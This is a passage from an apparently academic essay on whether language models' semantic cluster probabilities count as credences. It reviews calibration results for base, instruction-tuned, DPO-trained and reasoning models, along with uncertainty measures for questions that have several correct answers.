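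A defender could reply that the theory does refer to something inside the network that resembles a credence, namely its prediction of how its answers will be spread. That prediction pairs each meaning with a number, but it is about what the model will write, not about Australia. The theory also doesn't imply that a calibrated network uses the prediction. It is needed to correct a miscalibrated model, but once c equals a, the best correction is t = 0 and every multiplier is 1. The adapter test shows that a little training can extract the prediction from some models, but not that those models rely on it when they answer.

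The theory also assumes that what texts say roughly matches what is true, a premise the scoring argument for credences lacked. Its proofs show that when a model is tested on the same kind of question-and-answer text it was trained on, its confidence should match how often its leading answer agrees with that text, but they don't show that the text is right.

The experiments provide some evidence on this point because the researchers marked the answers against keys meant to be correct. Suppose a model simply reproduced the share of writers who give each answer. If 70% of writers were right about each question in a set, the model's semantic confidence would be 0.7 but its leading answer would always be right, so it would be badly underconfident. The calibration of base models on trivia therefore suggests that their answers don't merely reflect how many writers hold each opinion. After five correctly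 answered questions, a good text predictor should predict another correct answer, and its answers will vary to the extent that it can't identify the correct one. The resulting probabilities are closer to credences than the shares of writers would be, although a sceptic can still describe them as predictions of the next line in a quiz.

### What the calibration covers

The result concerns only the leading cluster. If a model gives Fincher 0.7, Coppola 0.2 and Tarantino 0.1, calibration implies that leading answers given 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Second-place answers given 0.2 could still be right 30% of the time or never. A believer would have a credence in each of the three propositions, and the result tests only the first of these credences.

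Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the theory doesn't extend to the full set of probabilities. With many possible answers, there are too many ways to shift probability between them for a model to learn which shifts would reduce the loss. Even estimating the calibration error would take too much computation.

Because calibration is an average, overconfidence about some questions can also cancel underconfidence about others with the same semantic confidence. The theory limits this when a model can easily recognise which group a question belongs to, because correcting each group separately is another easy improvement that training should have made. A base model should therefore be calibrated on history and on film separately, not just on the two combined. But the argument doesn't apply to groups the model can't recognise, such as obscure questions on which its sources happen to be wrong.

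Questions about common misconceptions are the clearest case where calibration might fail. In TruthfulQA, for example, the popular answer is often wrong, so the questions and their reference answers don't resemble typical training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that models may be miscalibrated on such questions, but did not test this. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Without an independent way to decide which questions are familiar, one could blame any failure on unfamiliar questions.

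The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and measured its average token probability after different prompts. Moving from a bare question to a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability clearly changed the calibration error in 11 of 20 combinations of base model and question set, and in 19 for the post-trained versions. Although average token probabilities are not cluster probabilities, these results give a reason to doubt that calibration found with one prompt will hold with another.

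### Why calibration doesn't settle whether the number is a credence

A number can be perfectly calibrated without being anyone's degree of belief. Suppose a program stores the answer key to a quiz. For each question, it selects the right answer with probability 0.7 and a wrong answer otherwise, then gives the selected answer in 70% of its replies to that question. Its semantic confidence is always 0.7, and its most frequent answer is right 70% of the time. But the 0.7 doesn't reflect any uncertainty about the quiz, because the program has all the right answers in memory.

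The theory's proof works for any collapsing function, including one that sorts replies by whether they contain a contraction such as "it's". If a base model could easily predict this feature of its replies, we would expect calibration there too under the theory. Among questions where the model gave a probability of 0.7 to replies with a contraction, 70% of the reference replies would contain one. That probability would be a forecast of wording, with no bearing on what the capital of Australia is. The same process could produce calibrated probabilities for meanings, so calibration alone can't show that those probabilities are more than forecasts of text.

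Calibration isn't necessary for credence either, since overconfident people still have credences. A base model might be calibrated on a set of trivia questions and badly overconfident once a researcher adds a thousand common misconceptions to the set, but it would still give Paris the same probability of 0.9. Whether that 0.9 is a credence doesn't depend on the other questions in the set.

Calibration shows that when a base model answers directly, a user can treat the cluster probability of its leading answer, with almost no correction, as the chance that the answer is right. If cluster probabilities are read as raw data, the function that converts them into this chance is therefore close to the identity.

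The result also weakens the objection that a model with credences might always give its best guess, because base models that did so would look very overconfident. If base models have credences and those credences are roughly accurate, both of which are still open questions, then they answer in proportion to their credences.

One would also expect a credence in a proposition to be available when someone else asserts it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* partly tests this for five Qwen3 models, using the base version's probabilities to rate answers that the post-trained version had written. On every set of questions, these ratings did worse than measuring how often the post-trained model's own answers agreed with each other. This is weak evidence against the credence reading, because the post-trained models may have reached their answers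 by reasoning that the base models could not assess. But it suggests that a base model's calibration is limited to its own answers.

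## Calibration after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning

Base models are calibrated because they are trained on log loss, which is lowest when the probability a model gives an answer matches how often that answer is right. Developers then train most chat models by rewarding answers that are correct or that people prefer. Models trained this way are often overconfident, and reasoning step by step changes their calibration again. If the cluster probability is a credence, both the training and the reasoning also change the model's beliefs, but it is not obvious how.

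### Why rewards concentrate probability on one answer

Suppose a model meets many questions that look alike to it, and its best answer is right on 60% of them. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gives its best answer with probability w, and otherwise gives an alternative that is right with frequency r, its average reward is

reward = 0.6w + r(1 − w)

When r is below 0.6, the reward rises linearly with w, so it is highest when w is 1.

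| How often the model gives its best answer | Reward if the alternative is always wrong | Reward if the alternative is right 40% of the time | Log loss if the alternative is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.673 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.778 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | infinite |

A model minimises log loss by giving the answer 60% of the time, but maximises the reward by giving it every time. The reward also doesn't encourage the model to express doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

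Training on human preferences has a similar effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. For answers A and B, let D be the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. When A is the better answer, the loss is

−log σ(β × D)

where σ is the S-shaped function from Platt scaling and β is a setting that the developer chooses. This is a log loss too, but it scores predictions of which answer people prefer, not of which answer is right. If people prefer A 60% of the time, the average loss is lowest when σ(β × D) is 0.6, which means that training multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 to the power 1/β. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets β to 0.05, which makes the factor about 3,300. A model that started with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would end with 0.9998 for A. Real training usually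 stops well short of this, but it moves in that direction.

Human preferences can also worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models, the networks used in place of human judges during reinforcement learning, often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct.

### What researchers found in 2023

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of calibration through the stages of training, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on Alpaca, a set of instructions written by a GPT model, and on a set of conversations written by volunteers. They then measured calibration on single tokens in ordinary text, the first token of names in Wikipedia sentences, and the letters chosen on multiple-choice questions.

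Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and tuning on the Alpaca dataset worsened it most. Calibration declined further with longer training on the same instructions, but it declined less when a small adapter was trained instead of the whole network. Applying reinforcement learning from human feedback to the model already tuned on Alpaca did not make calibration significantly worse.

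This need not contradict the argument about rewards. Supervised tuning uses log loss and reinforcement learning does not, but log loss favours calibration only on text like the training text. Several passes over a small, repetitive set of instructions can make a model overconfident on other text. Zhu and colleagues also used an adapter for the reinforcement learning, which had limited the harm in their other experiments, and started from a model that was already badly calibrated. Their result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. It also concerns tokens and letters, and a model could lose calibration on those while keeping it for meanings.

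### One model at three stages

Nakkiran and colleagues directly tested whether the probabilities given to meanings were calibrated in three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. Their theory predicts this because only the DPO stage departs from log loss on answers. According to the theory, nothing in such a model's training would keep it calibrated, though this does not imply that it must be miscalibrated.

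*Know When You're Wrong* reports the same contrast in a second family of models. It compares supervised tuning with DPO on identical data, both starting from an already instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. Supervised tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse. In the DPO runs, the rejected answer was a random wrong option or, for trivia and arithmetic, an empty reply. Neither kind of pair gives the model information about how likely its best answer is to be right.

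In the three-stage test by Nakkiran and colleagues, most of the damage to calibration came from preference optimisation. Supervised tuning seems to do harm mainly when the data are narrow or the model sees them too often. The common summary that "instruction tuning" destroys calibration, which also appears in their published abstract, is therefore inaccurate.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning before answering affects base and tuned models differently. The table gives the calibration errors that Nakkiran and colleagues found for Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. In the columns headed "sentence", the models answered in a full sentence without reasoning first.

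| Parameters | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

Reasoning made the base models' error roughly seven to fourteen times as large, but cut the tuned models' error by more than two thirds. (Tuned models that had to answer in a few characters did worst of all, with errors around 0.95. The researchers had discarded longer replies, because Qwen models often reasoned anyway, so that figure describes only the replies that remained.)

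With step-by-step reasoning, the base models were underconfident, which is the opposite of the usual error. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model does each step correctly 90% of the time. It reaches the right answer in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of its attempts. The other 41% go wrong in different places and end in many different wrong answers, none of which comes up often. The right answer is therefore almost always the most common one across 50 samples. On a set of such problems, the semantic confidence would be about 0.59 and the accuracy of the most common answer close to 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on grade-school problems, where the most common answer was nearly always right but had only a weak plurality.

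In this example, 0.59 is an accurate forecast of whether the next attempt will succeed, but it is too low as a degree of belief that the leading answer is right. A person who did the same sum ten times and got 72 six times and four different numbers the other times would be almost sure that the answer was 72. The spread of the answers measures how often the work goes wrong, and the person would treat it as evidence about the answer, not as the strength of their belief.

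Part of the tuned models' improvement in calibration is due to higher accuracy alone. If an overconfident model is right on 85% of questions, its calibration error cannot exceed 0.15, even if it gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question. Reasoning lowers this limit on mathematics by raising accuracy. The tuned models were still overconfident on the competition problems, but they were underconfident on the easier grade-school problems, like the base models.

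### Long scientific answers and current reasoning models

Müller and colleagues ran the largest test of tuned models that reason at length. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, including gpt-oss, Llama 4, Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They used eight sets of 250 questions, ranging from simple arithmetic to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology, and collected ten responses to each prompt. Responses averaged 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic and 2,403 on the graduate-level questions, where the reasoning models averaged 4,194.

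For arithmetic, the confidence in a response was the share of the other nine responses that reached the same number. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged separately whether each of the four options was correct, so agreement meant reaching the same verdict on that option. This measure was well calibrated across model families and question sets, but the three alternatives were not. When models stated a probability, they mostly picked from a few high values. When shown their own answer, they usually gave the word "true" a probability close to 1. The product of token-level confidences fell almost to zero on any long response.

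The result supports using agreement between samples as a warning, but it is weaker evidence that tuned models are calibrated over meanings in the earlier sections' sense. Three of every four options are wrong, so "no" is usually the correct verdict, and a model that rejects an absurd option in all ten samples is counted as both certain and correct. Answering without a list of options is harder, and the commercial models that Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested on open-ended questions were badly calibrated. Müller and colleagues also summarise calibration partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if a model's accuracy rose linearly with its confidence but was always 20 points below it. Their calibration plots would show that gap.

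A separate experiment measured the probabilities that models gave to the letters A to D. Most instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral gave probabilities as extreme as those of ordinary tuned models. The probabilities from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better. These two models compared several options in their reasoning, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

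Letter probabilities can be extreme while agreement between samples stays informative, because the two numbers leave out different things. Writing r for a reasoning text, the cluster probability is

p(c|x) = Σ p(r|x) p(c|r, x), over all reasoning texts r

Suppose seven in ten of a model's reasoning texts conclude that the answer is B and the other three conclude that it is C. At the end of each text the model just copies the conclusion, so the final letter gets a probability near 1 every time. The uncertainty is about which text the model will write, and you can see it only by sampling repeatedly. The cluster probability of B is therefore 0.7, even though the model doesn't give B a probability of 0.7 as the final letter at any point in a single run.

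That makes it harder to say when the model has the credence. A defender could say the model has it before it starts reasoning, since someone who sees a 0.7 probability that a calculation will leave them certain of B, and a 0.3 probability that it will leave them certain of C, should start with a credence of 0.7 in B. But then the model would need some idea, before it starts, of which answer its reasoning will reach. The adapter test found little of this in Qwen2.5 base models that reasoned through grade-school problems, so there is little sign that those models start with a credence that the 0.7 could measure.

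### Rewarding calibration during training

Rewards can damage calibration, but rewarding a model when its stated confidence matches the result may repair it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why this approach can stall. Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on what the model produces. A model that nearly always states 95% will rarely state 40%, so training rarely reinforces 40%, even when it would get a higher reward. The paper proposes supervised training beforehand to make the stated values more varied.

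In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the correctness of its answers and how much they agreed with each other, without using stated confidence. For each question, the model writes eight answers. A right answer earns 1, plus a bonus that grows with the share of the other seven that agree with it. A wrong answer earns only a bonus for the share that disagree with it. Suppose five answers are right and three are wrong. If the three wrong answers are identical, each disagrees with five of the other seven and gets a bonus of 5/7, or 0.71. If all three differ, each gets the full bonus of 1. A reward for correctness alone would give the wrong answers zero in both cases, so the model would lose no reward by repeating one wrong answer instead of giving different ones.

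The bonus cannot replace the reward for correct answers, because if nearly every answer to a question is wrong, the model can get almost the whole bonus by making its answers as varied as possible. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the bonus a low weight at first and raised it during training.

They trained instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. They then tested the models on new questions of that kind and on three other datasets. The table shows averages across the four datasets.

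| Model | Calibration error: before | Correctness reward only | With agreement bonus | AUROC: before | Correctness reward only | With agreement bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The bonus lowered the average calibration error by 35% to 57%. With the bonus, accuracy on the kind of question used in training was somewhat lower than with the correctness reward alone. Llama went from 19% to 31% correct with the correctness reward alone, but only to 27% with the bonus.

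The correctness reward alone harmed calibration much less than one would expect from the argument about rewards. The calibration error rose in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set and fell in the other five. One likely reason is that these models were already overconfident from earlier post-training. Another is that the training method compares the eight answers to a question with one another, so the model learns nothing from a question when all eight are wrong, and most answers on this training set were wrong at first.

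These results measure confidence as e^(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy, rather than as the cluster probability. For two clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this measure equals 0.72. It is never higher than the probability of the leading cluster, and is lower unless the clusters are equally probable. So if the model answered 72% of questions with that split correctly, it would be calibrated by this measure but overconfident by the leading cluster's probability of 0.9. The training made agreement a better guide to correctness, as the AUROC confirms, but it did not make the cluster probability an accurate estimate of the chance of being right.

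The gains on the other three question sets matter most for credences. For a network's answers to vary more on unfamiliar questions it would get wrong than on those it would get right, it needs some information that separates the two. Training on 10,000 questions of another kind is unlikely to have supplied all of that information. It is more likely that much of it was already in the network and that the bonus connected it to how much the answers vary. The resulting low agreement among answers is still partly an artefact of the reward, since a model with a best guess and some doubt about it would ordinarily just repeat the guess.

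### Why Lamb and colleagues found poor calibration

Lamb and colleagues write that "base models" are poorly calibrated over meanings. This seems to contradict the finding that base models are well calibrated, mostly because Lamb and colleagues use the word "base" differently. They use it for a model whose temperature has not been corrected, and all three of their base models were instruction-tuned. (Yu and colleagues similarly use "base" for a tuned model before their own training.) Nakkiran and colleagues included the same three tuned models in their experiments and found that tuned models in general were often overconfident.

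The two studies also differ in the number of samples, the method of grouping answers and the formulas for confidence, and Lamb and colleagues marked the leading cluster right if any of up to four answers drawn from it matched the reference. These differences are too small to explain the result. Drawing 10 samples instead of 50 adds only about 0.06 to the semantic confidence when two answers are equally probable, while even the simple counting measure had errors of up to 0.49 at fixed temperatures. The lenient marking would, if anything, have made overconfident models look better.

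Their good results on questions about a supplied passage fit the same explanation, because near-certainty does little harm to calibration when nearly every answer is right. A clean test would apply the same procedure to the untuned and tuned versions of each model and change nothing else.

### What tuning might have changed

Suppose a base model gives Fincher a cluster probability of 0.6 and its tuned version gives him 0.95, although the tuning data contained nothing about films. A defender of the credence reading can say that the model's belief changed. People do become more confident without new evidence, for instance after years of praise for sounding sure. On this reply, the number is still the credence, but a setting such as β, which a developer picks for unrelated reasons, could change a model's beliefs about every subject at once.

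Alternatively, the belief stayed at 0.6 and only its expression changed, because the model used to answer in proportion to its credence and now gives its best guess. The calculation with rewards predicts this. Lamb and colleagues' results also support it, since a single fitted temperature removed much of the overconfidence in their models, which it could not have done if the tuned probabilities had lost the information about which answers are doubtful. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite earlier work in which tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But Müller and colleagues found stated confidence almost useless in most of their models, and in some tuned models the letter probabilities were so extreme that no rescaling could recover a graded confidence. Even if only the expression changed, the cluster probability of a tuned model is no longer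 its credence.

Sceptics such as Wagner and Abend would say that the probability is a forecast of text before tuning and the result of a policy for earning rewards afterwards, and that it was never a belief. One finding gives this view some support. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports a result by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A credence in a proposition should not depend on who wrote the proposition down. Someone who thinks the probability is a credence can partly answer this by saying that a model may have reason to trust its own answers more than a user's, but that would justify a gap only where the model is in fact more reliable.

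### Evidence that would separate the interpretations

Calibration scores cannot distinguish between these three accounts, because all of them allow a base model to be calibrated and its tuned version to be overconfident. The model's other behaviour could distinguish between them. Smolin and Wilder's method, which infers a hidden degree of belief from bets and decisions, could be applied to the same model before and after tuning. The prompt would include worked examples so that the base model could do the tasks.

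| Interpretation | Fair price of a $100 bet on Fincher, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The belief changed | about $60 | about $95 |
| Only its expression changed | about $60 | about $60 |
| The number was never a belief | no steady relation to 0.6 | no steady relation to 0.95 |

Tuning might also change how a model bets, so a test that uses ordinary answers would be a useful check. Suppose Fincher and Coppola are the only candidates, and the prompt adds evidence for Coppola. If the model's credence in Fincher is 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so its best guess should switch to Coppola once the evidence is more than 1.5 times as likely if Coppola directed the film as if Fincher did. If its credence is 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1, and it should switch only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely. Giving the best guess every time makes the answers more uniform but does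 not change the point at which the best guess switches. If the tuned model still switched at about 1.5, tuning would have left its belief unchanged, whereas a switch near 19 would mean that tuning had changed the belief.

A sceptic would predict that the base model's cluster probabilities do not correlate with its switching points across many questions. If they did, the sceptic would have to explain why a mere habit of writing determines how much contrary evidence it takes to change the model's answer.

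## Questions that have several correct answers

Australia has only one capital, so a believer who becomes more confident that it is Canberra must become less confident that it is Sydney. But many questions have several correct answers. Suppose someone asks a model to name a planet in the solar system, and the model picks evenly among the eight. Each planet then has a cluster probability of 0.125, and the semantic entropy is log 8, or 2.08. Yet the model may be certain of all eight statements of the form "X is a planet".

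### Why the totals differ

Cluster probabilities can't add up to more than 1, because each reply the model might write belongs to only one cluster. Credences have no such limit when the propositions are compatible. Someone who knows the planets has a credence close to 1 in each of the eight statements, so the credences add up to about 8. This breaks no axiom of probability. For coherent credences in general,

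Σ cr(c is a correct answer) = expected number of correct answers, over all candidates c

The credences that each answer is correct add up to the expected number of correct answers. This total is 1 for the capital of Australia, 8 for the planets, and 1.5 for a prize that is equally likely to have gone to one person or to two. The cluster probabilities can match these credences only if the total is no more than 1.

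Grouping by meaning doesn't remove the difficulty. It merges paraphrases, but "Mars" and "Venus" rightly stay in separate clusters, and both are correct.

Multiplying each probability by the number of correct answers doesn't work either. It gives 8 × 0.125 = 1 for a model that picks evenly, but a model that names Saturn 30% of the time would get 2.4 for Saturn, and a credence can't exceed 1.

### Three propositions about one answer

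When a model answers "Mars", its cluster probability might concern the proposition that Mars is a correct answer, that Mars is the only correct answer, or that the model will answer "Mars". A well-informed person who knew how often the model gives each answer would have credences of about 1, 0 and 0.125 in these propositions, and only the last matches the cluster probability.

| Type of question | Example | What the cluster probability could measure |
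|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | "What is the capital of Australia?" | Credence that the answer is correct, credence that it is the only correct one, or the chance that the model gives it |
| Several correct answers, one requested | "Name a planet" | Only the chance that the model gives it |
| Several readings, each with its own answer | "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" | The chance that the model gives it, or a credence once the researcher has fixed the reading |
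| Several correct answers, all requested | "Name all the planets" | Credence that the whole list is right and complete, or the chance that the model gives that list |

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) includes the Pac-Man question. The game has 256 levels in total, but 21 before the difficulty stops rising. If a model takes the question to be about the total 60% of the time and is certain of both facts, "256" gets a cluster probability of 0.6. That number reflects only the model's doubt about what the user meant.

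A defender of the credence reading can partly fix this problem by asking the model for all the answers. A researcher can then sample many lists and measure the share that include Mars, and this share can be close to 1 for every planet at once. But the share also depends on how long the model's lists tend to be. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) includes a question about the members of the Commonwealth of Nations, and a model could stop after twenty countries without having a low credence that the others are members.

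*MAQA* contains 2,042 questions that each require several answers. Yang and colleagues found that uncertainty scores generally separated right from wrong answers less well on these questions than on single-answer ones. On world knowledge, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.64 for Qwen1.5 7B but only from 0.690 to 0.687 for Mistral 7B. This entropy measures uncertainty about the first token of each answer, not about clusters of meanings. Agreement between whole replies still helped predict whether the answers were correct.

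### When variety looks like ignorance

Researchers call a model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and variety that would remain even with full knowledge aleatoric uncertainty. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, separate the two with a reference distribution p\*, which states how probable each correct answer should be. With p for the model's cluster probabilities,

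−Σ p\* log p = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

H(p\*) is the entropy of the reference distribution and measures the legitimate variety among answers. KL(p\*‖p), which is Σ p\* log(p\*/p), measures the model's ignorance and is zero when the model matches the reference.

When a question has one correct answer, H(p\*) is zero and the ignorance term is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't give a high probability to any answer, including the correct one, so high entropy guarantees a high ignorance term. This helps explain why semantic entropy works on trivia.

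The guarantee no longer holds when several answers are correct. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the cluster probabilities can recover the ignorance term. For example, a model could give each of the eight planets a probability of 0.125 in response to two different questions. If the question is "Name a planet" and all eight are equally good answers, the ignorance term is 0. If the question is "Which planet is the hottest?", only Venus is correct and the term is 2.08.

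To test this on real models, they reworded 468 questions from *MAQA* and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a collection of questions from web searches, so that each called for one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then counted how often English Wikipedia stated each fact. Heat had 31 mentions, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, which gave reference probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

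For each question they sampled 30 answers, then checked whether questions with higher uncertainty scores had higher ignorance terms. On this test, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across three base models, semantic entropy scored 0.80 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on the *MAQA* questions and 0.61 to 0.67 on the AmbigQA ones. The gap was wider for larger models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on the *MAQA* questions. A small model's answers often vary because it hasn't learned any correct one, whereas a large model's may vary because it has learned several.

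The proof is more convincing than the experiment, because the ignorance term penalises a model for having a favourite answer. Suppose all eight planets have equal reference probabilities. The researchers substitute 0.01 for the probability of any correct answer that never appears in the samples. A model that always correctly answers "Saturn" then has an ignorance term of 1.95, not far below the 2.53 of a model that always wrongly answers "Pluto". The near-chance scores therefore show that entropy is a poor guide to how closely a model matches Wikipedia's frequencies, and a mismatch with those frequencies is not quite the same as ignorance of the facts.

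This matters most for post-trained models, whose entropy fell to zero on most of these questions. Such a model might give "Saturn" a probability near 1 and "Mars" a probability near 0. If these probabilities were credences that each answer is correct, the model would be almost sure that Mars isn't a planet.

### Putting an earlier answer in the prompt

The proof doesn't rule out methods that use more than one set of cluster probabilities. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed one in 2024, in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. Their idea is that a model that has learned the answer shouldn't change it just because the prompt suggests another.

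Tomov and colleagues implemented the method by sampling an answer and then repeating the question after a line stating that this was a possible answer. The researcher estimates the joint probability q(a, b) of answering a first and b second, and compares it with the product of the separate probabilities:

I = Σ q(a, b) log [q(a, b) / (q(a) q(b))], over all pairs of answers

In an invented example, a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each. If the suggestion makes no difference, all four pairs have probability 0.25 and I is 0, so the method treats the variety as legitimate. If the model repeats the suggested answer 90% of the time, the matching pairs have probability 0.45 each and the others 0.05 each. I rises to 0.37, which the method treats as a sign of ignorance. The cluster probabilities before the suggestion are the same in both cases.

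The method did little better than semantic entropy in their tests. With ten samples per question, the two scores were within 0.01 of each other in eight of the nine combinations of base model and question set. The exception was Gemma 3 12B on the *MAQA* questions, where the method scored 0.60 and semantic entropy 0.55.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues found it much worse than semantic entropy at predicting errors. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.01 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA for Qwen3 14B, while semantic entropy scored 0.42 and 0.64.

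Tomov and colleagues blame unrealistic assumptions about how models react to misleading context. In the planet example, the method could go wrong even without misleading context. A model that knows all eight planets might repeat "Saturn" to agree with the user, or avoid it to offer something new. Either habit makes the second answer depend on the first, which raises I even though the model knows every correct answer.

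### Separating the readings of a question

Other methods ask a model to clarify an ambiguous question. "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British version, which ended in 2003, or the American one, which ended in 2013. One approach samples answers under each clarification and subtracts the average entropy within clarifications from the total entropy. If the model gives each year half the time, the total entropy is 0.69. If it is certain of the year once it knows which series the user means, the entropy within clarifications is 0, so all 0.69 comes from ambiguity.

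In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) object that using the model's answers makes the calculation depend again on what the model knows. A model that knows only the American series may answer "2013" under both clarifications, which hides the ambiguity. When they kept the clarifications fixed but had a smaller model answer, the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions in AmbigQA usually fell, by up to 0.042.

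Nahum and colleagues therefore detect ambiguity without using answers. They have a model list clarifications of the question, group those with the same meaning and estimate how plausible each reading is. They then compute the entropy over the readings. This method did slightly better than the best one that used answers, with an average AUROC of 0.633 against 0.609 across three benchmarks, but all the methods were weak.

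Neither approach works for "Name a planet." The prompt has only one reading, so clarifying it leaves the entropy at 2.08, and the subtraction would count all of that as ignorance. Nahum and colleagues explicitly set aside questions that are fully specified but have several valid answers.

### Grading the similarity between answers

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, change the entropy measure instead of the prompt. They imagine asking two models which scientists contributed to probability theory. Each model's answers form three equally probable clusters, so semantic entropy is 1.10 for both. They argue that the second model should count as less uncertain, because its answers are closer in meaning and it is fairly confident that Kolmogorov and Laplace are both good answers.

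Their method puts the similarities between answers into a matrix, scales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two equally weighted answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 when s is 0, 0.33 when s is 0.8, and 0 when s is 1. With a suitable matrix, the method reproduces ordinary semantic entropy exactly.

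But similarity is different from compatibility. "Heat" and "oxygen" mean very different things, but both are components of the fire triangle. The years 1912 and 1913 are close together, but they can't both be someone's year of birth. One version of the method comes closer to measuring compatibility, because it gives some weight to pairs of answers that neither imply nor contradict each other. Nikitin and colleagues don't try to separate ignorance from variety, and their method produces a single number for the question, not a credence in each answer.

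### Limiting the claim to questions with one answer

A defender can reply that the credence reading was meant only for questions with one correct answer. Keeling and Street illustrate the inference from answer frequencies with a question about who directed *Fight Club*. Nobody proposed that a model doubts Mars is a planet because it names Mars one time in eight when asked to name a planet. Researchers can also limit their tests to questions with one correct answer.

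The restriction to questions with one correct answer is reasonable, but common question sets don't meet it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous, although researchers usually treat it as a single-answer set. More than half of the search questions used to build AmbigQA are ambiguous. Calibration measured on such sets averages over questions where the cluster probability could be a credence in the answer and questions where it couldn't.

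The cluster probabilities barely help to tell the two apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, both the number of clusters and their entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 for picking out ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and 0.56 in TriviaQA. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, but only 0.54 to 0.56 on TriviaQA, where a language model had supplied the labels. A reader can usually tell from the wording that a question like "Name a planet" has several correct answers. This is harder to tell with "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?", which has one answer for the continents and another for the ocean floor.

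It also matters how many correct answers the model assumes there are. Henri Becquerel, Pierre Curie and Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. A model that believed there was a single winner might name Becquerel 60% of the time because it was 60% confident that he won. A model that believed all three had won might name him 60% of the time because it tended to pick his name from the three. The answer key is the same for both models, but only the first model's 0.6 could be a credence that Becquerel won. To apply the restriction, a defender therefore needs evidence of how many winners the model believes there were.

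The sceptic needs no such evidence, because a cluster probability is the chance that the model gives an answer with a given meaning, whatever the type of question. A defender can still explain why this number would be a credence only in some cases. When a model is trying to answer correctly and believes that only one answer is correct, its replies can vary because of doubt but not because it is indifferent between good answers. In the planets example, indifference is enough to make them vary. This explanation predicts that separate yes-or-no questions about each answer would give probabilities near 1 for every planet, but about 0.7 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney if those were the model's cluster probabilities for Australia's capital.

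## Consistency across rewordings and logically related questions

Someone who is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia stays 70% sure when a friend rephrases the question, and is 30% sure that the capital is some other city. A cluster probability is defined for a single prompt, so it may change when a user rewords the question, and it need not be consistent with the probabilities the same model gives after other prompts.

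### Changing the wording

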